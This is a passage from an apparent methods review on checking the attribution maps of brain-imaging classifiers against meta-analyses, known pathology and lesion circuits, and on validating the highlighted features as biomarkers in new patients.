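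Researchers can partly get around this by also calculating the ordinary group difference for every region in their own sample and comparing that map with the meta-analysis. For a linear classifier, the Haufe transformation gives a similar map. If the group differences match the meta-analysis but the attribution map doesn't, the mismatch comes from how the classifier uses the data. If the group differences don't match either, no attribution map could be expected to.

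Published coordinates are also a selected sample. Studies that find nothing are less likely to be published, and published studies report only the peaks that passed a threshold. Some studies search only regions the researchers already suspected. Müller and colleagues explain that this last practice badly biases ALE, because the method tests whether peaks converge more than they would if they could fall anywhere in the brain. If 20 experiments searched only the amygdala, all their peaks would be there, and ALE would find strong convergence whatever the disorder's effects on the brain. The resulting map would then appear to support any classifier that highlighted the amygdala.

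Some of these restrictions are easy to miss. Müller and colleagues point to experiments that scanned only part of the brain and others that looked for group differences only where healthy people had shown activity. A careful meta-analysis excludes both, so its inclusion criteria are worth checking before looking at its map.

The pooled studies may also share the classifier's confounds, such as medication and head movement. Pooling 50 studies doesn't average these out, because they bias each study in the same direction. The map of a classifier that detects medication could therefore closely match a meta-analysis of medicated patients. Comparing the map with studies of unmedicated patients, where enough exist, is a stricter test.

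### Depression and the missing reference

Some disorders may have no reliable reference map. Müller and colleagues examined brain activity in depression during emotional and cognitive tasks. Earlier meta-analyses had each reported regions of abnormal activity, but hardly any of these regions matched across meta-analyses.

The researchers collected 57 studies with 99 experiments and 1,058 patients. All the experiments had to cover the whole brain, and the patients had to be currently depressed. They ran 16 meta-analyses, including separate ones for emotional tasks, cognitive tasks, memory, and positive and negative emotion.

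None of the analyses found any convergence. The p-values were above 0.47 for the emotional experiments together and above 0.29 for the cognitive ones. Restricting the analysis to experiments without certain confounds, such as medication or other diagnoses, didn't change this.

They attribute the earlier positive findings partly to the methods used. Some earlier meta-analyses included experiments that searched only part of the brain, most used a correction for multiple testing that is unsuitable for smooth maps, and some pooled so few experiments that a single experiment could produce a result on its own.

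Depression may still affect brain activity despite this finding. The studies averaged about 19 patients each, too few to detect small differences reliably, and they used many different tasks. Depression may also take different forms in different people. ALE can only show whether reported peaks cluster in the same places, and weak or varied effects won't produce such clusters.

Later work has softened the conclusion slightly. Saberi et al. (2020), in *Structural and functional neuroimaging of late life depression*, note that recent coordinate-based meta-analyses, including one from 2020, found no convergence in their main analyses but did find effects in restricted subsets. They suggest this may be because the data mix different kinds of patients. The subset effects could also be due to chance, since 16 independent tests at the 5% level have a 56% probability of producing at least one false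 positive. However, analyses of overlapping subsets are not independent, and a good study corrects for the number of tests.

Another response is to look for a shared network instead of a shared location. Ten studies might report ten different locations that are all strongly connected to one another. Researchers have since developed network-based meta-analyses to test this idea in depression. A network map could be a useful reference for a connectivity classifier, but it covers much more of the brain than a few clusters, so an unrelated attribution map will overlap with it more, and the spatial null model becomes even more important.

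Someone checking a depression classifier based on task activity should therefore not pick one of the older maps and report the overlap, because with half a dozen inconsistent maps available, one will probably match. It is more honest to state that no convergent reference exists and rely on tests of the highlighted feature in new patients. Müller and colleagues did not include structural scans or resting-state connectivity, so their result does not extend to classifiers using those data, which need their own references.

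### How to read a mismatch

When a map disagrees with a good reference, the first thing to check is the direction of the disagreement. A region that appears only in the reference is usually less serious, because its information may be redundant and the classifier may work well without it. A region that appears only in the map needs an explanation, because it could reflect a confound, a suppressor, an error of the attribution method or, occasionally, a discovery.

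The group differences in the study's own sample help to narrow this down.

| Group differences match the reference? | Attribution map matches the group differences? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The classifier uses only some of the affected regions, or uses suppressors or combinations. The map may also be unfaithful. |
| No | Yes | The sample is unusual or confounded, or the reference is weak. |
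| No | No | Either set of problems, or both. The map has no biological support. |

In the first row, occluding the unexpected region shows whether the classifier uses it. If it does, the researchers can test that region alone in patients and controls from outside the training set. In the second row, the site, age and movement checks are worth reviewing again before anyone proposes that the literature is wrong. When results from 100 patients contradict 77 studies, an unusual sample is a more likely explanation than an effect that all 77 studies missed.

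Some mismatches are only small shifts in position. Leonardsen and colleagues were surprised that the hippocampus was not prominent in their dementia maps, although the neighbouring amygdala and parahippocampal gyrus were. They think the network probably detects shrinkage from the gaps that open up around a structure, and that LRP does not locate relevance to the exact voxel. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and the same reasoning could explain away almost any small mismatch. They could test it by filling in the fluid spaces around the hippocampus in patients' scans, leaving the hippocampus unchanged, and checking whether the dementia score falls.

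Researchers who expect such shifts can decide in advance to count a highlight as correct when it lies within, say, 10 mm of the reference. They must apply the same margin to the random maps, because a wider margin makes chance matches more common.

A mismatch that remains after all these checks is a hypothesis that a particular region differs in patients, rather than a finding about the disorder. It is worth reporting as a hypothesis, alongside the overlap and the null result. Researchers can also compare the map with independent evidence other than meta-analyses. For some disorders, they know where the pathology begins and how it spreads, so they can use scores that weight each region by how severely the disease affects it.

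## Comparing the map with known circuits and pathology

A meta-analysis of brain scans can share the classifier's confounds. Evidence from tissue, injuries and treatment has different weaknesses, so a map that also agrees with this evidence is less likely to reflect a scanning artefact. Unlike a difference between group averages, this evidence can also show where a disease begins or which regions cause a symptom when damaged.

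### What each kind of evidence adds

Pathologists can work out the order in which a disease spreads through the brain by examining the brains of people who died at different points in the disease. For Alzheimer's disease, the Braak stages describe how tangles of the protein tau spread. In stages I and II, the tangles lie mostly in and around the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. In stages III and IV, they spread through the hippocampus and nearby temporal cortex. In stages V and VI, they spread through most of the remaining cortex, reaching the primary motor and sensory areas last.

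PET scans can show disease proteins in living patients, using a radioactive tracer that binds to the protein. The two main proteins in Alzheimer's disease are amyloid and tau. Tau is the better reference for a classifier of structural scans because it follows the loss of brain tissue more closely than amyloid, which builds up early across much of the outer cortex.

Strokes and other injuries give evidence about what causes a symptom, because the symptom follows the damage. *Using causal methods to map symptoms to brain circuits in neurodevelopment disorders* notes that injuries to different regions can cause similar symptoms when the regions belong to the same circuit. But even if damage to a region can cause a symptom, other patients with that symptom may have no abnormality in that region.

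Brain stimulation has a similar limitation, because a good treatment target is part of the relevant circuit but isn't necessarily where the disease acts. For example, stimulating the subthalamic nucleus relieves the movement symptoms of Parkinson's disease, although the cells whose loss causes most of those symptoms are in the substantia nigra.

Genetic evidence is more informative about the mechanism of a disease than about where in the brain it acts. Rare mutations in the gene for the amyloid precursor protein cause Alzheimer's disease, which is strong evidence that amyloid is involved but doesn't identify a region. Researchers sometimes compare an attribution map with the regions where risk genes are most active. Gene activity varies smoothly across the brain, so this comparison needs the same spatial null models as a comparison with a meta-analysis.

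### How firm the reference is

A reference is firm when several of these kinds of evidence point to the same place.

| Disorder | Expected location | Main evidence | Firmness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | Medial temporal lobe first, then most of the cortex | Post-mortem stages, tau PET | Firm |
| Parkinson's disease | Nigrostriatal pathway, from the substantia nigra to the striatum | Post-mortem cell loss, dopamine imaging, response to dopamine drugs | Firm |
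| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Loops linking the frontal cortex, striatum and thalamus | Surgery and deep brain stimulation in severe cases, imaging | Moderate |
| Schizophrenia | Dopamine in the striatum, with widespread cortical changes | PET, drugs that block dopamine receptors, imaging | Moderate |
| Depression | Prefrontal cortex and the cingulate cortex below it | Response to stimulation, inconsistent imaging | Weak |
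| Autism | No agreed circuit | Many genes with small effects, inconsistent imaging | Weak |

A mismatch between the map and known pathology is a serious problem for an Alzheimer's classifier. For depression or autism, neither a match nor a mismatch means much. An autism classifier that highlights the visual cortex, for example, doesn't contradict any settled account of the circuits involved.

The regions a map should highlight also depend on the type of scan. In Parkinson's disease, the substantia nigra loses cells, but it is small and ordinary structural MRI shows the loss poorly. The map from a classifier trained on such scans could reasonably omit the substantia nigra, whereas one from a classifier trained on dopamine imaging should highlight the striatum.

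### Writing the prediction first

Before anyone looks at the map, the researchers should write down four things and save them with a date. For an Alzheimer's classifier that uses structural MRI, the list might look like this.

| Item | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Regions that should appear | Entorhinal cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, parahippocampal gyrus |
| Direction | Less tissue in these regions raises the score for Alzheimer's disease |
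| Regions that should not appear | Primary motor cortex, primary visual cortex, primary auditory cortex, the edge of the brain |
| Change with stage | Medial temporal regions matter even in mild cases, and the parietal and lateral temporal cortex matter more in advanced ones |

They can then score each item separately. For the regions, a simple score is the probability that a randomly chosen region from the first row ranks above one from the third. Suppose the expected regions rank 1st, 2nd, 5th and 12th in the map and the unexpected ones rank 4th, 20th, 30th and 41st. The expected region ranks higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so the score is 0.88, compared with 0.50 expected by chance.

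Eight regions are too few for a strong test. There are 70 ways to divide eight ranks into two groups of four, and four of them score at least 14 out of 16, so the p-value is 4/70, or 0.057. Similarity between neighbouring regions weakens the result further. Longer lists of regions and comparisons with random smooth maps give a better test. The ranks should also use the average attribution per voxel, because totals favour large regions.

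Many maps don't show whether a region raises or lowers the classifier's score. To test this, researchers can replace the hippocampus in a patient's scan with a healthy one and check that the score for Alzheimer's disease falls. To test whether the maps reflect disease stage, they can compare maps from patients at different stages on tau PET.

### Who sets the weights

In *A Quantitative Evaluation Protocol for Assessing the Clinical Usefulness of 3D Saliency*, Chakroborty and Liu (2026) give each region a weight based on Alzheimer's pathology and measure how well the map's ranking follows the weights. A yes-or-no list, by contrast, counts the entorhinal cortex and the parietal lobe equally. The study compared five attribution methods on one pretrained convolutional network, a 3D DenseNet: backpropagation (the plain gradient), guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, its variant Grad-CAM++, and HiResCAM,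 which keeps more spatial detail. The two backpropagation methods matched the pathology best. Grad-CAM++ matched it poorly and was unstable.

The result of such a comparison can depend on who chose the weight for each brain region, and on the stage of the disease they chose it for. Suppose the score is the weighted sum of each region's share of the attribution. Map X has 50% of its attribution in the hippocampus and 10% in the lateral temporal cortex, while map Y has 20% and 60%. X scores higher if only the hippocampus is given weight, but Y scores higher if the two regions are weighted equally.

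| Weights (hippocampus, lateral temporal) | Map X | Map Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.3, for early disease | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 1.0 and 0.8, for late disease | 0.58 | 0.68 |

Both sets of weights are defensible, but they favour different maps. Weights should therefore come from measurements, such as average tau PET values in patients at the same stage as those in the study. If experts set the weights instead, several should do so independently, without seeing any maps, and the paper should report whether the ranking of the maps depends on whose weights are used.

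*Quantitative Evaluation of the Saliency Map for Alzheimer's Disease Classifier* (2024) proposes another alternative, the Volume Change Score, which compares the map with how much each region's volume changed by a later scan. It avoids hand-set weights but needs follow-up scans. Volume change is also much the same thing as what the classifier's input measures, so it is a less independent check than tissue or PET.

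A high score against pathology doesn't necessarily make a method faithful either. An earlier study, *Beyond Accuracy* (Chakroborty, Colafranceschi and Liu, 2025), replaced a trained network's weights with random ones. For one of its networks, a ResNet-18, the backpropagation and guided backpropagation maps from before and after the replacement had rank correlations of 0.60 or more. These two methods scored best against pathology, although on a different network. Using the same scoring weights on maps from an untrained DenseNet would show how much of the agreement comes from training.

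### Slowed rhythms in Alzheimer's disease

EEG has a different kind of reference, based on the strength of brain rhythms. People with Alzheimer's disease tend to have stronger slow rhythms, known as delta (below 4 Hz) and theta (4–8 Hz), and weaker alpha (8–13 Hz) and beta (13–30 Hz) rhythms. This gives an expected direction of change for each frequency band.

In *Aggregating XAI-based explanations to identify spectral–spatial patterns*, Rejer, Gago and Marozas (2026) trained networks on the EEG spectra of 35 patients and 28 controls. They kept each person's data within one of seven folds, and the networks averaged 85.6% accuracy. To explain the best of the seven networks, which reached 95.8%, they averaged LIME maps within each group and checked the results with SHAP.

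When Rejer and colleagues read the maps alongside the average spectra, they found the slowing expected in Alzheimer's disease: weaker alpha at the back of the head, weaker beta (mainly over the left temporal area) and stronger theta over the sides. On their own, the maps had seemed to contradict this pattern, because alpha stood out in the patients' maps and theta in the controls'. But an attribution map shows what influenced the decision, and an unusually weak alpha rhythm can be evidence for the disease.

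The network used the highlighted features. Removing the top tenth of the LIME map lowered the network's confidence in the correct answer by 0.40 for patients, compared with 0.04 for the Grad-CAM map. However, the direction of each change came from the average spectra, which the researchers could have calculated without a classifier. The difference between the two groups' LIME maps correlated at −0.40 with the difference in power, so the map alone would have misled anyone who read it as a picture of brain activity.

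The match is also less impressive because readers would have seen slowing in the opposite pattern too, with theta standing out in patients and alpha in controls. A stricter test would be to predict how the score responds to changes in each band. For instance, raising the alpha power in a patient's spectrum to the control average should lower the score for Alzheimer's disease. The study also left out frequencies below 4 Hz because they dominated the spectra, so it couldn't test the predicted rise in delta.

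### Searching the literature afterwards

Most papers make no prediction and only cite earlier studies that mention the highlighted regions. In *Digital pathology of the living brain*, for example, Vuyyuru, Korra and Nenavath (2026) trained a network on functional MRI scans of 300 people with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and 460 controls from six sites. Their HiResCAM maps highlighted the right caudate (part of the striatum, deep in the brain) and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

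Both regions are plausible, since many researchers link ADHD to circuits between the frontal cortex and the striatum. But the studies that Vuyyuru and colleagues present as independent corroboration report changes in the right cingulate cortex, the supplementary motor area and the left middle frontal gyrus, which overlaps with the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. None of these regions is the caudate, and the paper links them to it by saying they are functionally connected to the same circuits. Elsewhere it cites a machine learning study that does mention the caudate, along with the putamen and thalamus. To support its claim of reduced prefrontal activity in ADHD, it cites a paper whose title is about detecting mild cognitive impairment.

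The caudate result has other problems. Vuyyuru and colleagues report a Dice overlap of 0.61 between the caudate and the "top decile" of the map. If that means the top 10% of voxels, the figure is impossible, because the caudate fills less than 1% of the brain, which limits the Dice to about 0.18. The p-value beside it comes from comparing the size of the highlighted area in HiResCAM and Grad-CAM, so it doesn't show that the caudate stands out from other regions. The paper also gives the map's original resolution as 6 × 7 × 5 cells in one place and 16 × 16 × 14 in another. On the coarser grid, each cell would be about 3 cm wide and have several times the volume of the caudate.

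The network may not have been detecting ADHD. Its accuracy was 98.7% in ordinary cross-validation but averaged only about 76% on held-out sites. (The paper reports an average of 78.4%, but it also reports 76.1% for five of the sites, and adding the sixth, at 65.8%, can't raise the average.) Vuyyuru and colleagues attribute the gap to scanner differences. The maps cover 231 validation participants, which fits the study's single 70/30 split better than its held-out sites, so the maps probably describe a network trained on data from every scanner.

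The researchers designed one version of the images to preserve detail in the caudate, so they apparently expected it to matter. They could have written down that prediction and tested it against other deep structures.

### Why almost any region finds support

Common disorders have large literatures, and many of the studies are small enough to produce chance findings. Suppose that, for each of 60% of brain regions, at least one study of a disorder has reported a change. If a map highlights five regions at random, the chance that at least one of them has such a report is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. If regions connected to the reported ones also count as supported, the figure might rise from 60% to 80%, and all five highlighted regions would then have support about a third of the time.

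The 2025 Alzheimer's study by Chakroborty and colleagues shows how flexibly the literature can be used to support an attribution map. They listed the six regions with the most attribution for a patient and for a healthy control. The patient's regions were mainly frontal and temporal, which they linked to the progression of the disease. The control's included frontal, sensorimotor and cerebellar regions, which they linked to normal thinking and movement. The middle frontal gyrus was on both lists, and they found support for it in the literature in both cases.

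The hippocampus was missing from the patient's list. Chakroborty and colleagues suggest this was because the patient was 85, the atlas draws the hippocampus as a small region, or the network detected shrinkage around it. Any of these could be true, but if a plausible explanation is enough to excuse a missing hippocampus, no map could fail the check. Region size alone may explain the list. In one map, the middle frontal gyrus received 5.97% of the attribution, but it takes up roughly 5% of the atlas, so it would receive nearly as much if the attribution were spread evenly over the brain.

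### A blind comparison with decoy maps

Researchers can measure how much a literature search proves by running the same search on maps that should have no support:

1. They make 19 decoy maps by training the same network on shuffled diagnoses, using a different shuffle for each.
2. They process the real map and the decoys identically, list the top regions of each, and put the 20 lists in random order.
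3. Several experts who haven't seen the results search the literature for each list, with the same time limit, and rate how well it fits the disorder.
4. The researchers average the ratings and see where the real map ranks.

If the real map is no better than the decoys, it has a 1 in 20 chance of coming first. Adding more experts makes the ratings more reliable but doesn't change that chance, because there is only one real map. If most of the decoys also get good ratings, a literature search is not a useful check for that disorder.

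Decoy maps from networks trained on shuffled diagnoses show whether the match with known circuits and pathology depends on the real diagnoses, but they can't reveal a confound. A network that has learned to detect head movement could highlight frontal regions and get a high rating. Maps from networks trained to predict movement, age or another disorder are therefore useful as extra decoys.

### Patients with one diagnosis differ

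All of these checks assume that a disorder affects roughly the same parts of the brain in different people. *Regional, circuit and network heterogeneity of brain abnormalities in psychiatric disorders* (Segal, Parkes and colleagues, 2023) tested this in 1,294 people with one of six psychiatric diagnoses and 1,465 controls. The researchers estimated how much grey matter each person should have in each region and looked for extreme deviations from that estimate. Fewer than 7% of people with the same diagnosis had an extreme deviation in the same region.

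This is a serious objection to any list of expected regions for a psychiatric disorder, but it doesn't rule out a small change that most patients share. Suppose a disorder lowers every patient's volume in a region by half a standard deviation, and "extreme" means at least 2.6 standard deviations below normal. Only about 1.8% of patients would then count as extreme, compared with 0.5% of controls. A classifier could still learn the shared shift, and a group map could correctly show it.

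Segal and colleagues also found more agreement at a larger scale, with the departures falling within common circuits or networks in up to 56% of people with the same diagnosis. A prediction for a psychiatric classifier should therefore specify a circuit as well as regions, although a circuit is easier to match by chance because it covers more of the brain.

If a classifier responds to each patient's own abnormalities, a patient's attribution map should match that patient's departures from normal better than it matches another patient's. This test works even when patients with the same disease have different abnormalities. Some people with Alzheimer's disease, for example, have early damage at the back of the brain, so a map that highlights visual areas could be right for them.

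### Circuits inferred from lesions

Many recent circuit maps come from lesion network mapping. Researchers take the location of each patient's lesion and look up which regions it connects to in an average connectivity map from healthy people, often about 1,000 of them. They then combine the results for patients with the same symptom. If C is the table of healthy connections and lᵢ marks the regions damaged in patient i, then

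combined map = C × average of lᵢ

If the lesions are scattered widely, the average of lᵢ is nearly the same for every region. The combined map then mostly shows each region's total connections, whatever the symptom. For example, suppose a hub region connects strongly to regions A, B and C, which connect only weakly to one another. The map highlights the hub for lesions in A and B and also for lesions in B and C, even if the two pairs cause different disorders.

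van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, argue that this has happened in practice. According to VU Amsterdam, van den Heuvel's university, many studies found almost identical networks for different disorders, and even randomly generated brain changes led to the same general patterns. A classifier whose map highlights well-connected regions could then match the published circuit for almost any disorder.

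Supporters of the method reply that its results do differ between conditions. Siddiqi, who has co-authored more than 30 papers using it, says in The Transmitter's *overdue debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* that he was sceptical at first and tried to make it fail with strict statistical tests, but its output remained specific to each condition. *Brain lesions causing parkinsonism versus seizures map to opposite brain networks* drew on two earlier studies that included comparison lesions. One had 29 lesions that caused parkinsonism and 135 that did not, and the other had 347 lesions associated with epilepsy and 1,126 that were not. Subtracting the comparison lesions removes the pattern that all lesions share.

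Opposite networks are better evidence than identical ones, but they aren't conclusive. If one broad pattern dominates the healthy connections, two unrelated contrasts can both resemble it, with the same sign or opposite signs. The head movement example showed the same effect in the Haufe-transformed weights of unrelated classifiers.

A better reply to both objections is to compare the real locations with random ones while keeping the healthy connections fixed. *Heterogeneous Negative Gray Matter Volume Deviations Converge on a Shared Depression Circuit* does this for depression. The patients had lost grey matter in different locations. The researchers randomly moved each patient's locations, preserving their number, their shapes and whether they lay in the cortex or deeper. The real locations converged on some regions more than the random ones did.

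That rules out the simplest version of the criticism, but it doesn't show that the circuit is specific to depression. Grey matter loss from another disorder, or measurement errors that occur more often in certain places, could also converge more than random locations do. Repeating the analysis in patients with other diagnoses would test this. Until such comparisons are routine, a match with a lesion-based circuit is moderate evidence at best. Researchers should also report how well the classifier's map matches the lesion-based circuits of unrelated disorders.

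### When the map contradicts a known circuit

The known circuits and pathology of a disorder can be incomplete, so even a strict check should leave room for discoveries. For example, post-mortem work on Parkinson's disease led many researchers to think that in many patients the pathology begins lower in the brainstem or in the olfactory system, before it reaches the substantia nigra. This added earlier stages to the known pathway without removing the nigra. New findings about a well-understood disorder will usually add to what is known in this way, so a map that shows a new region alongside the expected ones is more believable than one that shows only unexpected regions.

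If the expected regions are missing from the map, researchers should first compare patients with controls directly in those regions. If the patients in an Alzheimer's study don't differ from controls even in the hippocampus, they may have an unusual form of the disease or have been misdiagnosed, or the scans may be poor.

An unexpected region needs support from a different kind of evidence. Suppose that 5 of every 100 unexpected highlights are real, and that a follow-up test detects 80% of the real ones but also passes 5% of the false ones. On average, 4 real and 4.75 false highlights pass, so a highlight that passes has only a 46% chance of being real. If it also passes a second test with the same error rates, the chance rises to 93%, provided the two tests make independent errors. A second group of patients whose scans were acquired and processed in the same way may reproduce the original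 confound, so a PET or tissue study that finds a change in the same region is much stronger evidence.

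## Testing the highlighted feature as a biomarker in new patients

A map that agrees with tissue, PET and lesion evidence gives good reason to think that the disorder involves the highlighted region, but it doesn't show that measuring the region would help diagnose, predict or treat the disorder in new patients. To find out, researchers set the classifier aside and define a simple measurement of the highlighted region or connection. They fix every detail of the measurement, then test it in people whose data weren't used to train the classifier.

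### Turning a highlight into a measurement

The attribution score itself is unsuitable as the biomarker because it belongs to one trained network and retraining can change it. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group recommends describing a biomarker by its name, its source, the biological reason for expecting it to matter, the method of measurement and the units. The core of that description might look like this for two hypothetical highlighted features.

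| | Highlighted region | Highlighted connection |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Volume of both hippocampi divided by the volume inside the skull | Correlation between the signals of the right amygdala and the right motor cortex |
| Source | Structural MRI with 1 mm voxels | Ten minutes of resting functional MRI, eyes open |
| Method | One version of one program | One atlas, one filter, one correction for head movement |
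| Units | Per cent | Correlation, from −1 to 1 |
| Expected direction | Lower in patients | Higher in patients |

If the measurement is to give a yes-or-no answer, it also needs a cut-off, which researchers should take from the training data.

New participants are essential because choosing the best of many features exaggerates its effect. Suppose a study compares 100 patients with 100 controls on 71,631 connections (every pair of regions in a 379-region atlas), and none of the connections is related to the disorder. Each group difference has a standard error of about 0.14 standard deviations. If the differences are independent, the largest will be about 4.4 standard errors from zero, an effect size (d) of about 0.6. A paper could report this as a moderate effect, but it would disappear in a new sample.

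The new sample has to be large enough to detect whatever group difference remains. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly 16/d² people in each group. That is 64 per group for a d of 0.5, but about 550 for a d of 0.17.

### Stages of validation and kinds of biomarker

The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group says that data from discovery studies are usually not enough to validate a biomarker, and it divides the remaining work into stages.

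| Stage | Question | Example for hippocampal volume |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical validation | Does the test measure what it should, accurately and repeatably? | Two scans of one person give nearly the same volume, on different scanners too |
| Clinical validation | Does the measurement identify or predict the clinical state of interest? | A low volume forecasts dementia in people with mild memory problems |
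| Qualification | Has a regulator formally concluded that drug developers can rely on it for a stated use? | Trials may use a low volume to select people likely to get worse |

A biomarker's stated use is called its context of use, and evidence for one context doesn't automatically carry over to another. A brain volume that works for selecting trial participants may be useless for diagnosing someone in a clinic. Clinical utility is a separate question, since a test can be accurate without improving anyone's health or care.

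The kind of biomarker determines what kind of study researchers need. For a diagnostic biomarker, they need to study people whom doctors suspect of having the disorder, including those who turn out not to have it. For a prognostic one, they need to measure patients at the start and follow them. For one that predicts treatment response, they need a comparison treatment, preferably with patients assigned at random.

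| Patients who improve | On the drug | On placebo, case A | On placebo, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong connection | 60% | 45% | 30% |
| Weak connection | 40% | 25% | 30% |

In case A, the drug helps an extra 15% of patients whether the connection is strong or weak. The connection predicts who will improve but doesn't help decide who should take the drug. In case B, the drug helps an extra 30% of patients with a strong connection and only 10% of the others. A study that gave everyone the drug would provide only the data in the first column, which can't distinguish the two cases.

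Cancer imaging has the same problem. *Radiomics and deep learning for immune checkpoint inhibitor outcomes* (Wu and Chen, 2026) describes a model that predicted treatment response in 151 people with liver cancer. All of them received three treatments together, so the predicted response can't be attributed to any one treatment.

### Whether a second scan gives the same answer

Researchers usually summarize repeatability with an intraclass correlation, here calculated across people instead of across the features of a map. It is the share of the variation in a measurement that comes from lasting differences between people. Single functional connections have low repeatability. *The YOUth cohort study* reports an average of 0.36 for connections between cortical regions in adults, and most connections in *Test-retest reliability of the human functional connectome over consecutive days* fell between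 0.40 and 0.60. Longer scans help only up to a point. In *Nine minutes is enough*, averages levelled off at 0.35 to 0.40 for scans of up to 13 minutes. Brain activity measured during a task is no more repeatable. The meta-analysis in *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* found an average of 0.397 across 90 experiments.

Errors in individual people's measurements cancel out in a group average, so the average can look reliable even when the individual measurements are not. In the YOUth data, the whole group's average connectivity pattern correlated at 0.95 between the two sessions. A biomarker has to work in one person, so it can't rely on this averaging.

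Low reliability also shrinks the difference between patients and controls:

observed d = true d × √reliability

With a reliability of 0.36, a true effect size (d) of 0.5 appears as 0.3, and a study needs nearly three times as many people to detect it.

In *Computational mechanisms of neuroimaging biomarkers uncovered by multicenter resting-state fMRI connectivity variation*, Yamashita, Yamashita and colleagues (2025) measured these errors in repeated scans of 84 people who travelled between 29 sites. They compared them, on the same scale, with the differences between patients and controls in a separate dataset. The table gives median sizes across connections, and the travellers' figures come from the newer of two projects.

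| Source of variation in a connection | Typical size |
|---|---|
| Same person, different scanning runs | 0.138 |
| Different people | 0.107 |
| Different scanners | 0.026 |
| Schizophrenia compared with controls | 0.029 |
| Autism compared with controls | 0.020 |
| Depression compared with controls | 0.019 |

The typical effect of a disorder is at most about a fifth of the change between two runs in the same person. Only 0.3% of connections differed by more than 0.1 between autistic people and controls. But combining many selected connections into a weighted sum increased the disorder's effect almost 15-fold relative to the variation between and within people.

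A weighted sum of connections can be a usable biomarker even if no single connection in it is. This is legitimate as long as the weights are fixed and researchers claim only that the sum is a biomarker. An attribution map makes it tempting to mistake the accuracy of the whole combination for evidence that the most strongly highlighted connection is a biomarker.

### Sixteen connections for autism

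Yahata, Morimoto and colleagues made the best-known attempt to test a small set of connections in new patients, in *A small number of abnormal brain connections predicts adult autism spectrum disorder* (2016). They scanned 74 autistic adults and 107 controls at three Japanese sites and calculated 9,730 connections per person. Their algorithm discarded connections related to site, age, sex and other nuisance variables, then kept 16 of the rest. The classifier scored each person by a weighted sum of those 16 and labelled people with positive scores as autistic. They then applied it, without retuning, to people outside the training data.

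| Participants | Autistic / controls | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, training data, leaving out one person at a time | 74 / 107 | 85% | 0.93 |
| US, seven sites | 44 / 44 | 75% | 0.76 |
| US, with looser entry criteria | 63 / 63 | 71% | 0.74 |
| Japan, later participants on a new scanner | 27 / 27 | 70% | 0.77 |

The outside results are well above chance. According to Yahata and colleagues, researchers had rarely tested earlier autism classifiers on independent groups. The one exception they name, a classifier based on structural MRI, exceeded 80% sensitivity and specificity in British data but fell to chance in Japan. Medication is unlikely to explain the 75%. About half of the autistic training participants took psychiatric drugs, but the main US group excluded anyone with a recorded prescription. The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from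 about 66% to 84% for the main US group and from 58% to 82% for the new Japanese one.

Several of the same researchers later trained a new classifier on 730 Japanese adults. *Generalizable neuromarker for autism spectrum disorder across imaging sites and developmental stages* (Itahashi, Yamashita and colleagues, 2023) reports that it was 78% accurate in new Japanese adults but only 62% accurate in adults from the US and Belgium. Even these figures may be too high, because the researchers harmonised the validation data with ComBat and set it to preserve the effect of diagnosis, which requires the diagnoses of the people being tested. Without harmonisation, the accuracies were 67% and 60%. Part of that drop may be due to real scanner differences, which harmonisation also removes.

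Itahashi and colleagues then examined each connection separately, which anyone claiming a biomarker should do. Of the 141 connections that mattered most to the classifier, 42 differed in the same direction in all five datasets. That is 30%, compared with 13% of all connections, so the classifier relied partly on differences that recur. But the other 99 reversed direction at least once. Some reversals are noise. In the smallest dataset, which had 22 autistic people and 38 controls, a connection with a true effect size (d) of 0.2 would differ in the wrong direction about 23% of the time. With only one dataset, researchers can't tell which of the highlighted connections would reverse.

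Selected connections have small effects when tested individually. Yamashita, Itahashi and colleagues chose connections in one dataset and measured them in others in *Unsupervised feature computation-based feature selection robustly extracted resting-state functional connectivity patterns*. Depending on the selection method, the effect sizes (d) were 0.25 to 0.40 for depression, 0.28 to 0.37 for schizophrenia, and 0.16 to 0.17 for autism. If both groups are normally distributed and equally large, a connection with a d of 0.17 can classify people with at most 53% accuracy. A difference that small may be worth studying to understand autism, but it is too small to use for diagnosis.

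### How much effect sizes vary between disorders

The usefulness of brain age as a biomarker depends heavily on the disorder. A model trained on healthy people estimates a person's age from a structural scan, and researchers subtract the person's real age to get the brain age gap. Researchers compared this gap across nine conditions, using scans from 45,900 healthy people and 2,698 patients. The last column gives the best accuracy the gap would allow on its own, under the same assumptions as before.

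| Condition | d | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.97 | 69% |
| Tobacco use disorder | 0.72 | 64% |
| Schizophrenia | 0.53 | 60% |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 0.45 | 59% |
| Depression | 0.28 | 56% |
| Autism | 0.06 | 51% |
| ADHD | 0.01 | 50% |

The confidence interval for autism runs from −0.04 to 0.16, so the true difference may be zero. This rules out brain age as a marker of autism, though other measurements may do better. The Alzheimer's figure is large for brain imaging, but the cut-off still misclassifies nearly a third of people.

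Brain age also does not distinguish the disorders from one another. A high value could mean dementia, schizophrenia or heavy smoking, and many people with schizophrenia smoke.

### Severity and other diagnoses

If a measurement reflects the disorder, it should usually be more abnormal in people with more severe symptoms. Researchers need to test this among patients only. Suppose patients and controls differ by 0.8 standard deviations on the measurement and by 3 on a symptom questionnaire, with no relation between the two within either group. Pooling equal numbers of patients and controls would still give a correlation of 0.31, entirely because of the group differences.

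Yahata and colleagues avoided that mistake by using only autistic people. They predicted the communication score from a standard clinical observation with a correlation of 0.44. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the correlation was the best among eight scores, and 16 randomly drawn connections predicted the score as well 4.8% of the time. The researchers also fitted new weights for this prediction, so it didn't test the classifier's own score. The 58 people in the analysis seem to be the autistic participants from the training sites, where 35 and 23 had taken the assessment. A fixed score tested in new patients would be much more convincing.

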